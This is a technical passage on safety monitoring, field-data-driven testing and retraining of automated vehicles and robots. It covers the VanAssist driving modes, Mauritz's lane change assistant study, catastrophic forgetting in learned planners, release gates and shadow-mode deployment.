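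How early the decision module must switch depends partly on how often it checks the gap. The delivery robot needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second on a dry floor. If the module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks. The module must therefore switch while the gap is still at least 2.2 metres.

Aniculaesei and colleagues describe several variants of the pattern. In Certified Control, the main controller must supply evidence that its proposed action is safe, for example from lidar data. The monitor only has to check this evidence, which can be easier than working out a safe action itself. Another variant divides the proof among a system's components, and its developers used it to prove that a ground rover would avoid collisions, keep enough energy and complete its mission. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) presents a cooperative form.

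Simplex was designed to guard against unreliable controllers, and unforeseen situations are harder to handle. The decision module has to detect that the system is close to danger, and it may not be able to in a situation nobody anticipated. The assumptions behind the simpler controller may not hold there either.

### Driving modes and the remote operator

VanAssist, a German project on parcel delivery that ran from 2018 to 2021, gave an electric delivery vehicle more options than a single backup. Its software chooses among five driving modes:

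| Mode | What the vehicle does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Drives normally with a large safe zone | The vehicle's driving system |
| Limited autonomous | Drives more slowly with a smaller safe zone | The driving system and the remote operator together |
| Remote manual | Follows the remote operator's controls | The remote operator |
| In-place manual | Follows a driver on board | The driver on board |
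| Emergency stop | Brakes and stays stopped | The human safety driver, usually the remote operator |

The safe zone consists of an inner part, which covers the vehicle's braking distance, and an outer part, which adds a constant margin. The inner part shrinks as the vehicle slows, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Both parts must be free of obstacles in fully autonomous mode, but only the inner part must be free in limited mode, so the operator has to watch for obstacles in the margin.

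Suppose a rubbish bin narrows the road. The bin is inside the safe zone, so the vehicle stops and informs the operator. The operator looks at the live camera and lidar data, switches the vehicle to limited mode and lets it creep past. Once the road is clear, the operator confirms this and restores full autonomy. If children are playing in the road, the operator waits for them to leave. If leaves cover the camera, someone on the spot has to remove them. In the VanAssist scenario, the postman does this.

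The vehicle never leaves an emergency stop on its own. This is a sensible precaution, but every false alarm then needs a person. If each of 100 vehicles stops needlessly once an hour and each stop takes two minutes to resolve, the work occupies more than three operators full time. Several stops at once would create a queue, like the one Waymo's confirmation requests caused during the San Francisco power cut.

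Aniculaesei and colleagues built the mode switching as a state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and permitted changes between them. A model checker can examine every possible sequence of changes and find any that break a safety requirement. This guarantee applies only if delays in the sensors and in the connection to the operator are negligible. A developer therefore has to monitor the connection too, and the vehicle needs a safe reaction that works without the connection.

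### The VanAssist trials

The researchers first tested these functions on a 1:8 scale model car, on an indoor track made of one-metre mats. They tried the operator's controls, placed an obstacle in the safe zone and covered a camera. The obstacle and the covered camera each triggered an emergency stop, after which the operator could return the car to autonomous driving.

The researchers then moved to PLUTO, a full-size electric vehicle, on a test track in Braunschweig. PLUTO had eight lidar sensors, which produced far more data and more noise than the model car's single sensor. Some of the points did not correspond to any real object. The researchers filtered points by height and grouped the rest into objects. PLUTO then drove several laps without needless emergency stops.

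In the main test, PLUTO drove towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. The researchers adjusted the safe zone and the detector until the vehicle always stopped at least 1 metre from the obstacle. The 2025 article gives the speeds as 5 to 20 metres per second and describes the emergency stop as starting 1 metre before impact. Stopping within 1 metre from 20 metres per second would take about twenty times the acceleration of gravity, so the earlier account must be closer to what happened.

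These trials show that the parts work together on a real vehicle. They are weaker evidence of how reliably the vehicle stops, because the researchers tuned the settings on the same kind of run they report, used only stationary obstacles on the track, and published no count of runs or failures. The researchers also acknowledge that the height filter does not always separate the ground from relevant objects. The vehicle could therefore fail to detect a person lying in the road.

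VanAssist left out the situation monitor, so an unfamiliar scene would not have triggered an alarm if the picture was sharp and the safe zone was empty.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

An emergency stop is reasonable on a test track but may cause an accident on a motorway. Aslam and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an immediate safe stop may not be available at highway speed. A driver approaching at 130 km/h needs about 150 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking on a dry road. If a car has stopped in the lane behind a bend where drivers can see only 100 metres ahead, a driver at that speed can't brake in time to avoid it.

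Engineers therefore plan a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which the French research project PRISSMA defines as one that minimises risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The manoeuvre should end in a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which a crash is less likely. On a motorway, the vehicle could continue slowly to a hard shoulder or the next exit before stopping. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites evidence that the timing of the manoeuvre and the choice of how to stop affect safety after a fault.

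Pulling over requires good perception, but the alarm may have gone off because perception was unreliable. Stopping in the lane relies less on the sensors but leaves the car in a worse place. A developer has to decide in advance, for each type of road and each type of alarm, how far the car may still drive and which sensors it may rely on.

Developers also need to measure how often the manoeuvre works. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests using the success rate as an indicator for automated trucks that leave their operational design domain. The definition of success matters because a truck that comes to a smooth stop in a live lane has completed a manoeuvre but may have increased the danger.

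### The 2026 Connected Dependability Cage

The 2026 cage adds the missing situation monitor and a backup perception method. Its normal perception combines several neural networks, and if one network's output differs from the majority's, the system excludes that network and keeps driving. If the anomaly monitor detects something outside the training data, the system switches to a simple program without machine learning. This program groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by shape and size, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It is meant to provide enough information about the surroundings for the system to keep driving with restrictions or make a controlled stop.

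This applies the Simplex idea to perception and addresses the problem of pulling over with unreliable sensors. The simple program may also miss some people, such as someone lying on the ground who doesn't fit the cylinder, so the car would have to treat every unclassified cluster in its path as an obstacle.

Either monitor also automatically starts recording the sensor data and perception results, so that developers can see each network's output for the scene. The retraining after the scene with the actor lying down used such a recording.

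The tests covered only two scenes, the box and the actor lying down. The Volkswagen carried three lidar sensors and four ordinary cameras, but the tests used only the front-facing sensors, and the anomaly monitor used a single camera. Both alarms ended in an emergency stop, which was harmless in a car park. On a motorway, a car would need to switch to the simple program instead, and that switch has not been tested.

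The researchers plan a quantitative evaluation on public roads. False alarms matter as much as detections in this evaluation, and measuring them requires a lot of ordinary driving. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor flags fewer than one in 10,500 ordinary frames, they would need about 31,500 independent frames without a false alarm, from many different streets and in different weather and light.

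## Turning field records into new requirements and tests

A field record shows that a situation was new or that the system broke a rule, but not why. Developers have to find the cause before they know whether to change the software, the requirements, the tests or the monitor.

### What a useful record contains

A single moment is rarely enough to explain a failure, so the car in Mauritz's framework keeps its most recent abstract situations, which are simplified descriptions of the traffic around it. It stores them in a ring buffer, a fixed-size store in which each new entry replaces the oldest. After an alarm, the software saves the current situation, the contents of the buffer and a description of the problem.

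The buffer has to reach back well before the alarm because the decisive mistake may have happened much earlier. *AeroRSI* (2026), a study of drone navigation, tested whether different actions before a collision would have saved the flight. In the first round, they did at 64% of the points one action before the collision and at 56% of the points 16 actions before it. Developers who recorded only the last action would miss most of these opportunities.

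The record should also name the software version that caused the alarm, because engineers may have replaced that version by the time they read the record. According to Mauritz, they can read the data from a test vehicle within hours to weeks. If a customer's car has no wireless connection, they may have to wait months or years for its next workshop visit.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the lane change assistant starts to move left and a test driver takes over. The same intervention can have five different causes:

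| What the engineers find | Cause | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| A car behind was 8 metres per second faster, so the rule forbade the lane change | Implementation fault | The software, plus a test that reproduces the fault |
| A car 5 metres behind was 4 metres per second faster, and the rule allowed the lane change | Wrong requirement | The rule, then the design, safety analysis, software, monitor and tests that depend on it |
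| A car from the far lane moved into the same gap, and no rule covers this | Missing requirement | A new rule, followed by the same chain of changes |
| A motorcycle was riding between two lanes, where the scene description can't place a vehicle | Unmodelled environment | The scene description, the environment assumptions and the simulator, and perhaps the rules |
| The left lane was free, but a false alarm made the driver take over | Faulty monitor | The monitor, plus a check of its earlier results |

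Replaying the raw sensor data is a good first step because it can quickly expose a false alarm. The engineers can then ask whether the behaviour was acceptable, and only after that whether it complied with the rules. If they check compliance first, they may close the case of the car 5 metres behind as "compliant".

Correct diagnosis matters because a faulty requirement affects the design and the safety analysis as well as the implementation, while an implementation fault affects only the implementation. If engineers patch the software when the requirement was wrong, the next version may repeat the behaviour, because its developers will work from the same requirement. Correcting the requirement also changes the standard for earlier tests, so situations that passed under the old requirement need checking again.

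The function monitor can't detect a missing requirement, so developers have to learn of one from drivers, remote operators, incident reports or the situation monitor. A record from the situation monitor shows only that nobody had tested the scene. Developers have to turn the record into a test and run it before they know whether there is a fault to diagnose.

Developers of newer systems similarly need to sort failures by cause. *DriveFoundry* (2026) covers driving software that generates several possible manoeuvres and ranks them. If the right manoeuvre was missing, the developers add training examples of it. If it was there but ranked too low, they review how the software assessed the consequences. If the chosen manoeuvre was not feasible, they check the facts about the scene and the rules. A person decides which entries to correct.

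AI can do some of this work. In *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model examined videos of 80 attempts by a robot arm and named both the stage that failed and the cause. Both answers matched the human labels in 69 cases. Giving the model a second try raised this to 74, but in normal use someone would have to notice that the first answer was wrong. In the remaining six cases, the camera had shifted slightly or the lighting had changed, so a developer should be especially careful about letting such a model rule out a change in the environment as the cause.

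With hundreds of records, developers also need to decide which to work on first. *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting a robot's failures by type and collecting new data for the most frequent ones. Ranking by frequency suits a robot that handles clothes, but in traffic a rare failure can be the worst one. *DriveFoundry* also takes into account severity, how well the data cover the scene, disagreement between models and the cost of labelling.

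### From a recording to a test

Tesla's data engine also uses collected cases to update unit tests, according to Ullrich and colleagues. Mauritz explains in more detail how collected cases can be turned into tests.

The software groups consecutive alarms into a sequence and removes immediate repetitions. It then has to infer what the other vehicles did, because the record contains only their positions at successive moments. Suppose one car is behind the assistant's car in the same lane and another is behind it in the left lane. A moment later, only the left lane has a car behind. The left-lane car may have stayed there while the other dropped out of range, or it may have dropped out of range while the other moved into the left lane. Both explanations fit the record, so a thorough developer would test both.

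To find all the explanations, the software tries every combination of manoeuvres and keeps those that lead to the next recorded situation. The lane change study lists four manoeuvres for the assistant's car and eight for every other vehicle. If each vehicle may also stay where it is, three other vehicles give

$$(4+1)\times(8+1)^3 = 3{,}645$$

combinations for a single step. Most won't match the next situation. The software also considers "ghost objects", which are vehicles just outside the recorded area that could have driven into it.

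The method also discards lane changes across a solid line. This saves work, but real drivers sometimes cross solid lines, so a safety test should include such lane changes. A developer would do better to keep them and mark them as illegal.

The results go into a situation graph, in which each node is an abstract situation and each link is a possible change from one situation to another. If two recordings contain the same situation, their paths meet there. A test can then follow one recording up to that situation and continue with the other, which produces a sequence that no car has recorded.

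Paths through the graph can be very long, and long tests are fragile. If a simulated car accelerates slightly too late in the first minute, it may not be in position for a manoeuvre in the third minute. Mauritz therefore cuts the path into short scenarios, each built around one manoeuvre of the assistant's car. A scenario needs enough time before the manoeuvre to show what led to it and enough afterwards to show whether the car reached a safe state. The cautious choice is the longest lead-in and follow-up found for the same manoeuvre elsewhere in the graph.

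A scenario still lacks most of the numbers a simulator needs. A car may be recorded only as "more than 5 metres per second faster", while the simulator needs an exact speed. Engineers can choose values near the limit, in the middle of the range and at its far end, such as 5.1, 10 and 20 metres per second. Combining these with three speeds for the assistant's car, three distances and three road curves turns one scenario into $3^4 = 81$ tests. Road design standards help keep the curves plausible.

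The engineers also have to define the expected result. The function monitor can check whether the assistant broke a rule, but a car that stays in its lane and misses its exit may not break any.

### Checking that the tests are realistic

Joining recordings can create impossible traffic. A car behind the assistant's car might be travelling at 32 metres per second in Monday's recording and 45 in Tuesday's, but the graph labels both "faster than the assistant's car". If a test joined them within one second, the car behind would have to accelerate at 13 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car can manage. Mauritz calls for realism checks but does not specify any. Limits on acceleration, braking and the distance between vehicles would be a reasonable start.

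A test can stay within these limits and still predict real performance poorly. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a robot arm's surroundings in a simulator and compared the success rates of 24 trained versions in simulation and on the real robot. The correlation was 0.76, which is high enough to find promising versions, but they acknowledge that success in the simulator does not exactly estimate success in reality.

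Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, give a reason for more caution. They edited reconstructions of real streets so that a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle, then trained ReCogDrive, a model that plans driving from camera images and instructions, in two stages. In the second stage, the model's own actions changed what it saw next. In simulation, it passed safely in 43% of runs after the first stage and 86% after the second.

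On a test track with a dummy as the pedestrian, the version from the first stage passed safely in four of five trials and the version from the second in only two, although the second had done better in the simulated tests. Five trials are too few to show that the second version was worse, but a developer relying on the simulated tests would have chosen it with great confidence.

### What the records leave out

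Field records mostly show ordinary traffic and contain too few dangerous situations. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 100,000 kilometres, ten test cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day will meet it about once every 33 days. Mauritz warns that a system will therefore improve quickly in everyday traffic but slowly in critical situations, which matter most for safety.

The situation monitor filters out scenes that developers have already tested, but an ordinary scene with one more car may still count as new. Developers can choose test routes that produce many new situations, but they should also check whether those situations are dangerous or just different.

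A more serious problem is that the abstract situation includes only the objects and properties named in the requirements. It could describe the towed pickup in Phoenix as a vehicle in a particular lane, but could not show that it was travelling at an angle. A test built from this description would contain an ordinary vehicle, so the system would probably pass, and the developers might conclude that the problem was solved.

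Engineers can avoid this by saving camera and lidar data with the abstract situation and having a person compare the two. Mauritz left recording raw sensor data to future work, while the 2026 dependability cage records it. If the comparison reveals something new, such as the angle of a trailer, engineers must add it to the specification and the scene description. They must also rerun earlier tests, because the situations stored from those tests won't contain the angle.

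Records saved after alarms are biased in another way, since they mostly show trouble. If every test contains a danger, a car can pass them all by braking all the time. Luo and colleagues therefore paired each scene with an otherwise identical one without a pedestrian. When they removed these pairs from the training data, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress score in the empty scenes fell from 0.67 to 0.22 because it had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there.

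The records also depend on the software version. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a driving planner improved over several rounds by learning from its own failures. Early rounds produced many corrections of outright failures, and later rounds still produced examples of risk and conflict. Tests built only from the first version's records would miss the problems typical of later versions.

### The lane change study

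Mauritz tried the cycle on an industrial lane change assistant. A project partner used the requirements to write 24 test cases, which together ran for just under 15 minutes. A person assessed each test, and the function monitor checked it separately. The person marked 22 tests as passed and the monitor 16. No test failed both checks, so only 14 passed both.

The person recorded a failure in two tests where the car did not do what the engineers expected. In one, it could not take up the off-centre starting position that the test required. In the other, it failed to reach an exit through a line of closely spaced cars, a fault the developers fixed in a later version. The monitor recorded a pass in both tests because the car made no forbidden lane change.

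The monitor failed eight tests, for three different reasons:

| Tests failed | Unsafe observations | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 320 | The assistant broke requirements while changing lanes |
| 3 | 223 | The monitor lacked data on the position and length of slip roads |
| 2 | 191 | The assistant and the monitor interpreted unknown lane markings differently |

Only the first three tests clearly revealed faults in the assistant. The missing data on slip roads also affected three tests that the monitor passed, so developers have to examine passes as well as failures.

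The unknown markings exposed a gap in the requirements. The assistant treated an unknown marking as no marking and allowed the lane change, while the monitor treated it as a line the car must not cross. The assistant's interpretation could take the car across a solid line. The monitor's is safer, but it would block lane changes wherever the camera can't read a faded line. Someone has to choose one and write it into the requirement.

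An earlier problem came from a wrong requirement, FR_2_3, which said the assistant must prevent lane changes when the car was more than 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane. Every car exceeds that distance as it moves into the next lane, so the monitor flagged every lane change as unsafe, including correct ones. The researchers changed the requirement so that it no longer applied once a lane change was under way.

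The assistant itself needed no repair, but the reworded requirement still doesn't apply if the car starts a lane change and then straddles the line for 20 seconds. A time limit would close this gap, but the monitor checks one moment at a time and can't measure how long a manoeuvre takes.

### Experiment 1: tests and real traffic

During the 24 tests, the situation monitor saved 266 of the 301 abstract situations it encountered, counting each situation once per test. It lost the rest because writing the files took too long. The results table gives 734 as the number recorded, but the figures for the individual tests show that this is the number of unsafe observations and that the two totals are swapped.

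Mauritz kept only situations from the 16 tests that the monitor had judged as passes, and 77 remained after he removed duplicates. Up to 36 of them came from the two tests that the person had judged as failures. "Tested" in this study therefore means that the monitor found no broken rule, not that the assistant did what its engineers wanted.

The researchers then compared these 77 situations with random simulated traffic and with recordings from two German motorways:

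| Drive | Duration | Observations | Different situations | Already tested | Unsafe, all in untested situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated track 1, first run | 10:37 | 18,419 | 567 | 14.92% | 0.01% |
| Simulated track 1, second run | 10:30 | 18,484 | 624 | 12.19% | 0.00% |
| Simulated track 2, first run | 10:48 | 18,679 | 488 | 15.58% | 2.17% |
| Simulated track 2, second run | 10:38 | 17,879 | 518 | 16.74% | 0.63% |
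| A39 motorway | 6:34 | 7,885 | 974 | 1.57% | 1.98% |
| A2 motorway | 5:53 | 7,078 | 1,078 | 0.68% | 2.70% |

The text of the thesis gives the highest coverage in simulation as 15.58%, but the second run on track 2 reached 16.74%. The percentages appear to be shares of all observations, since 0.68% of 7,078 is about 48, while 0.68% of 1,078 is not close to a whole number. Elsewhere, the thesis applies them to the different situations.

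Coverage was roughly ten times lower on the motorways than in the simulator. The engineers had written the simplest test for each requirement, often with a single slow car ahead to trigger a lane change. Real traffic was much more varied. On the A2, the monitor recorded about three different situations per second, compared with less than one in the simulations. The A2 also has three lanes in each direction, and Mauritz attributes its lower coverage to the original tests, which modelled only two.

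This is strong evidence that these 24 tests did not represent real traffic and that random simulated traffic did not show how large the gap was. It is weaker evidence about hand-made tests in general, because a team could write more complex ones. With coarser scene descriptions, the same tests would also have covered more of the motorway traffic.

The assistant never behaved unsafely in a situation that the monitor had classed as tested. Mauritz takes this as a sign that the abstraction was adequate. If it had grouped safe and dangerous scenes together, some tested situations should later have turned out to be unsafe.

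The real-road evidence for this result, though, is only about 172 observations, 48 from the A2 and 124 from the A39. The monitor made 20 observations a second, so they cover less than nine seconds of driving. Even if all 172 were independent, finding no errors would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most 1.7%. Observations this close together are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The simulations add about 10,900 observations without an error, but they don't include the sensor problems of a real road.

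### Experiment 2: tests from the A2 recording

The researchers next built seven tests from situations on the A2 that the first tests had not covered. These tests were much closer to real traffic. On average, each contained ten other vehicles, which carried out more than ten manoeuvres. The researchers identified the manoeuvres by hand, chose one set of parameters for each scenario and did not use the situation graph. The study therefore does not show how well the automatic version of the method works.

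The new tests increased the number of stored situations from 77 to 369. When the researchers reran the A2 recording, coverage had risen from 0.68% to 10.37%.

The researchers measured this gain on the same recording they had used to build the tests, so a large increase was likely even if the tests were no use for any other road. The result shows that they could reproduce part of the recorded traffic in a simulator, but not that the tests prepared the assistant for new traffic. Repeating the measurement on the A39 would have been a fairer check, but they did not do so. They could also have built the tests from the first three minutes of the A2 recording and measured coverage on the rest.

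Even on the same recording, the tests covered only about 37 seconds of a drive lasting nearly six minutes. Mauritz suggests that developers could reach satisfactory coverage on motorways, because new situations appear more slowly as a drive goes on. That may be true, but two drives of about six minutes can't show how many situations remain unseen.

The 10.37% also includes situations in which the assistant had failed. It broke requirements in three of the seven new tests. The method counts only successful tests, but the researchers stored the situations from the failed tests anyway because they had so few. Up to 100 of the 292 added situations came from these three tests. The store therefore no longer contains only situations that were tested and found safe, and a developer who used it in a real car would suppress alarms in situations known to cause trouble.

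The new tests found failures that the original 24 had not covered, which is arguably more useful than the increase in coverage. The researchers went from recordings to tests and back to monitoring, but they couldn't repair the assistant because they had no access to its source code. The share of unsafe observations on the A2 stayed at 2.70%.

The experiment also shows why developers should choose tests by how much coverage each adds to the existing set. The fifth test covered a large share of the recording on its own but added almost nothing to the total, because earlier tests had already covered most of its situations. The third test had only average coverage but raised the total most.

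### Later studies with more than one cycle

In recent studies, researchers went further than Mauritz could by retraining the system and measuring it again after each round. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes such a cycle with an evaluation set collected in conditions that training never includes. This prevents the problem in the A2 experiment, which used the same recording as both source and measure.

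Luo and colleagues set aside 200 simulated scenarios that they did not use for training or for choosing between versions. After each round, they measured how often the model failed at different levels of difficulty and generated more training scenes at the levels where it failed most. Yu and colleagues started from failures of a real robot arm, rebuilt the scenes in a simulator and varied only the conditions that seemed to have caused each failure. They then retrained the robot and put it back to work.

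| Task | Before | After each round | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm stacks bowls | 30% | 80%, 90%, 95% | 20 trials with the real robot |
| ReCogDrive avoids a hidden pedestrian | 39.0% | 66.7%, 70.8%, 75.1%, 74.6%, 76.5% | 200 sealed simulated scenarios |
| AutoVLA, a second driving model, avoids a hidden pedestrian | 26.1% | 39.6%, 51.9%, 54.4%, 57.8%, 57.9% | The same 200 scenarios |

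The first round helped most in all three cases. For the robot arm, the difference between 90% and 95% is one trial, so the third round may not have helped. The robot's trials also used the kinds of failure conditions that the training had targeted, so they test unforeseen situations less well than the sealed set does.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether looking for failures again after each round helped. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1% when they updated the failure rates every round, 72.3% when they kept using the rates from the first round, and 69.1% when they spread the new scenes evenly. Just over half of the improvement came from knowing where the model failed at first, and the rest from checking again as it changed. The study used failures from scenes the researchers had constructed, so it doesn't show how well the approach works with records from a fleet.

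A later round of development can fix important problems even when the average score barely changes. In the fourth round of *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report*, the average share of the task that the robot completed rose only from 80.5% to 81.4%, but its rate of full success rose from 50% to 75%. The remaining failures had occurred near the end of the task, so they had little effect on the average. Developers should therefore track individual stages as well as overall results. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) recommends the same. In that project, repeated rounds and careful cataloguing of data helped, but the robot's final success rate still fell short of expectations.

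Improvement on one task may also hide losses on another. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) evaluates a robot on 22 tasks after each round. The researchers give the system no corrections from failures on some of these tasks, but still check those tasks for regressions.

Luo et al. and Yu et al. kept their definitions of success fixed, so every failure led to new training data. Neither method could have corrected a requirement like FR_2_3, and more training to meet it would only have taught the assistant to stop changing lanes.

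## Retraining the system and testing the new version

New training examples can fix the fault they were collected for but make the system worse at something else. For instance, examples of pickups towed at an angle may worsen a network's predictions for ordinary trucks. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Developers also have less evidence that the new version is dependable, because the old version drove most of the miles that support their trust in the system.

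### Why a network loses old skills

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts to reduce the error on the examples the developers supply. If they supply only towed pickups, training doesn't measure the error on ordinary trucks, so it may change weights that worked for both in ways that make the network worse on ordinary trucks.

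To measure forgetting, researchers train a network on several skills in turn and test all of them after each stage. If $Q_{i,j}$ is the score on skill $j$ after stage $i$, and there are $n$ stages, the usual measure is backward transfer:

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(Q_{n,j}-Q_{j,j}\right)$$

Backward transfer compares the network's final score on each skill with its score just after it learned that skill, so a negative value means forgetting. But someone who wants to replace a system in service needs to compare the new version with that system. The difference is $Q_{n,j}-Q_{0,j}$, where $Q_{n,j}$ is the new version's score on skill $j$ and $Q_{0,j}$ is the score of the system in service.

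The two comparisons can give very different results. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which plan a car's path using a list of surrounding objects. They trained the planners on seven groups of recorded driving scenes, one group after another, and then had each version drive in simulation, scored from 0 to 1. Over 12 PlanTF runs, backward transfer was −0.007, which means almost no forgetting. Yet the final versions scored 0.135 below the planner they were meant to replace. Most of that loss had already occurred by the time the network finished training on each group, and backward transfer measures only changes after that point.

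### Remedies for forgetting

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, in which developers mix stored old examples into the new training data. *H2C* (2025) replays a small selection of old samples to a network that predicts the paths of road users. This reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average.

Developers can also constrain how the weights change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the training error:

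$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how important the weight $\theta_i$ was for the old skills, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A high $\lambda$ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports this trade-off for EWC, which limited general forgetting well but left the largest share of hard cases unsolved. The paper's own method, which adds small adapter modules for hard cases, reduced the forgetting of individual cases by 41% compared with retraining the whole network.

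Li and colleagues compared four ways of retraining. In three, they froze the original network and trained only small adapters. They used the adapters alone, with replay of 512 stored examples per earlier group, or with projection, which removes the part of each change that would disturb responses to earlier inputs. The table shows one run of each method. "Lost" counts the scenes, out of 56, that the deployed planner passed and the new version failed, and "gained" counts the reverse.

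| What the researchers trained | PlanTF score (deployed: 0.528) | Lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score (deployed: 0.823) | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

Replay and projection protected Diffusion Planner almost completely, but PlanTF got worse under every method. Training only a few weights did not in itself prevent damage. The adapters made up only 0.61% of Diffusion Planner's weights, yet training them without replay or projection did the most damage.

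Nearly all of that damage came from one group of scenes, labelled "stationary", which was last in this run. When the researchers moved the group earlier, the planner's performance collapsed at that point instead, and the next update largely undid the harm. A developer who tested only the final version would not notice that an intermediate version, which cars might have used for a month, drove badly.

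The most thorough remedy is to retrain on all the old and new data together. Li and colleagues tried a partial form of this, starting from the deployed planners and training on all seven groups mixed together. PlanTF then scored 0.480 with all weights trained, and Diffusion Planner scored 0.822 with adapters. Both recovered much of the loss but didn't beat their deployed versions. On a larger set of 630 scenes, every final version from the runs in the table scored below its deployed planner, including the two that seem slightly better above.

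The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that more data of a relevant kind can leave a planner worse than before, even with a standard remedy in place. It does not show that retraining can't improve a planner. Li and colleagues used one fixed recipe, kept the last version of each run whatever its results, and did not mix in the planners' original training data. A company would adjust the recipe and discard bad versions. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples were of the type the group was named after. Luo and colleagues' robots and Yu and colleagues' driving models did improve over several rounds, but both teams chose new data to address known failures and measured mainly those failures.

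Retraining from scratch on everything avoids the effects of order, but it takes the most computing time and requires the developer to keep all the old data. It also replaces every weight, so the system's behavior on any case may change. In experiments by Li and colleagues, two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes.

### How an average hides regressions

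Suppose the old version handles 94% of 1,000 test cases correctly. The new one fixes 3% of the cases and breaks 2%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 20 | 940 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The new version raises accuracy from 94% to 95%, but 20 of its 50 errors are regressions, cases that the old version handled correctly. Reporting only the overall accuracy would hide them. If the 30 repaired cases are clumsy parking manoeuvres and the 20 regressions involve pedestrians at night, the new version is more dangerous.

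The improvement may also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would still occur about one time in five. A developer should therefore examine the changed cases, and test more of the same kind, before concluding that either the gain or the loss is typical.

An average can also stay flat while many individual results change. In the 12 PlanTF runs, Li and colleagues compared 576 results from just after each group was learned with the results at the end of the run. The planners had lost 116 passes and gained 117. Some of these changes are random, as the differences between seeds show, so a developer needs to know how many cases change when only the seed changes. Regressions beyond that number are probably due to the update.

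### Release gates

A release gate is a condition that a new version must meet before it moves to the next stage. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to judge whether its system is ready, on the grounds that no single metric is enough. To catch regressions, the gates have to apply to classes of scenarios separately, and they can reasonably differ in strictness:

| Class | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
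| The fault that prompted the update | Pickups towed at an angle | The new version passes cases that its training data did not contain |
| Failures that could kill | A person lying in the road | No lost case without an explanation and a repair |
| Failures that cause delay | A missed parking space | Losses stay below a limit that the developers chose before testing |

Such gates are unreliable when a class contains few test cases. Li and colleagues had only eight scenes per group, so they could not draw firm conclusions about any one group. They estimate that detecting a change of 0.05 in a planner's overall score would take 63 to 90 scenes per group. A developer needs about 300 runs without a failure to show that a class has a failure rate below 1%.

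Having many classes also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer checks 20 classes and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has got worse. When a check raises an alarm, it is better to test that class again on fresh cases than to dismiss the result as chance.

The kind of test matters as much as the number. In an open-loop test, software compares the planner's intended path with the recorded path of a human driver. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, and its actions affect what happens next. Li and colleagues found that a gate based on the average distance between the two paths would have passed 6 of the 12 retrained PlanTF versions, all of which scored lower than the deployed planner in closed-loop simulation, although the difference was statistically clear for only some of them. Open-loop tests were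 still useful for spotting a complete collapse. They need little computing, so developers can run them first, but should base the decision to deploy on a closed-loop test.

Waymo uses simulation for regression testing too, alongside closed courses and public roads, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022).

### Shadow mode and staged release

A version that passes its gates in simulation still has to meet the real world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends this order:

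1. tests on scenarios kept out of training
2. stress tests in a simulator
3. replay in a digital twin
4. shadow mode beside the software in service
5. a limited release with safeguards, known as a canary release
6. full release, once the developers have tested monitoring and rollback (the return to the old version)

In shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and records what it would have done, while the old version keeps control. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first openly proposing this for mass-produced cars, as a way to select data. To decide whether to release the new version, developers find the moments when the two versions disagree and judge which was right.

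Shadow mode exposes the new version to real traffic at almost no risk, but it is an open-loop test because the old version still controls the car. If the new version would have braked two seconds earlier, the test can't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time. The old version also keeps the car out of situations that the new one would have created. A short drive with the new version in control can therefore reveal faults that months in shadow mode did not.

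Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a staged process on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of new skills. Before activating a skill, their software checked whether other programs could still call it, whether existing safety rules still constrained it, whether its behaviour had worsened, and whether the robot could still recover from a failure. When the robot adopted every new skill immediately, it completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of the activations were unsafe. With the staged process, it completed 67.4%, and no activation was unsafe. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the regressions, which isolated tests had missed.

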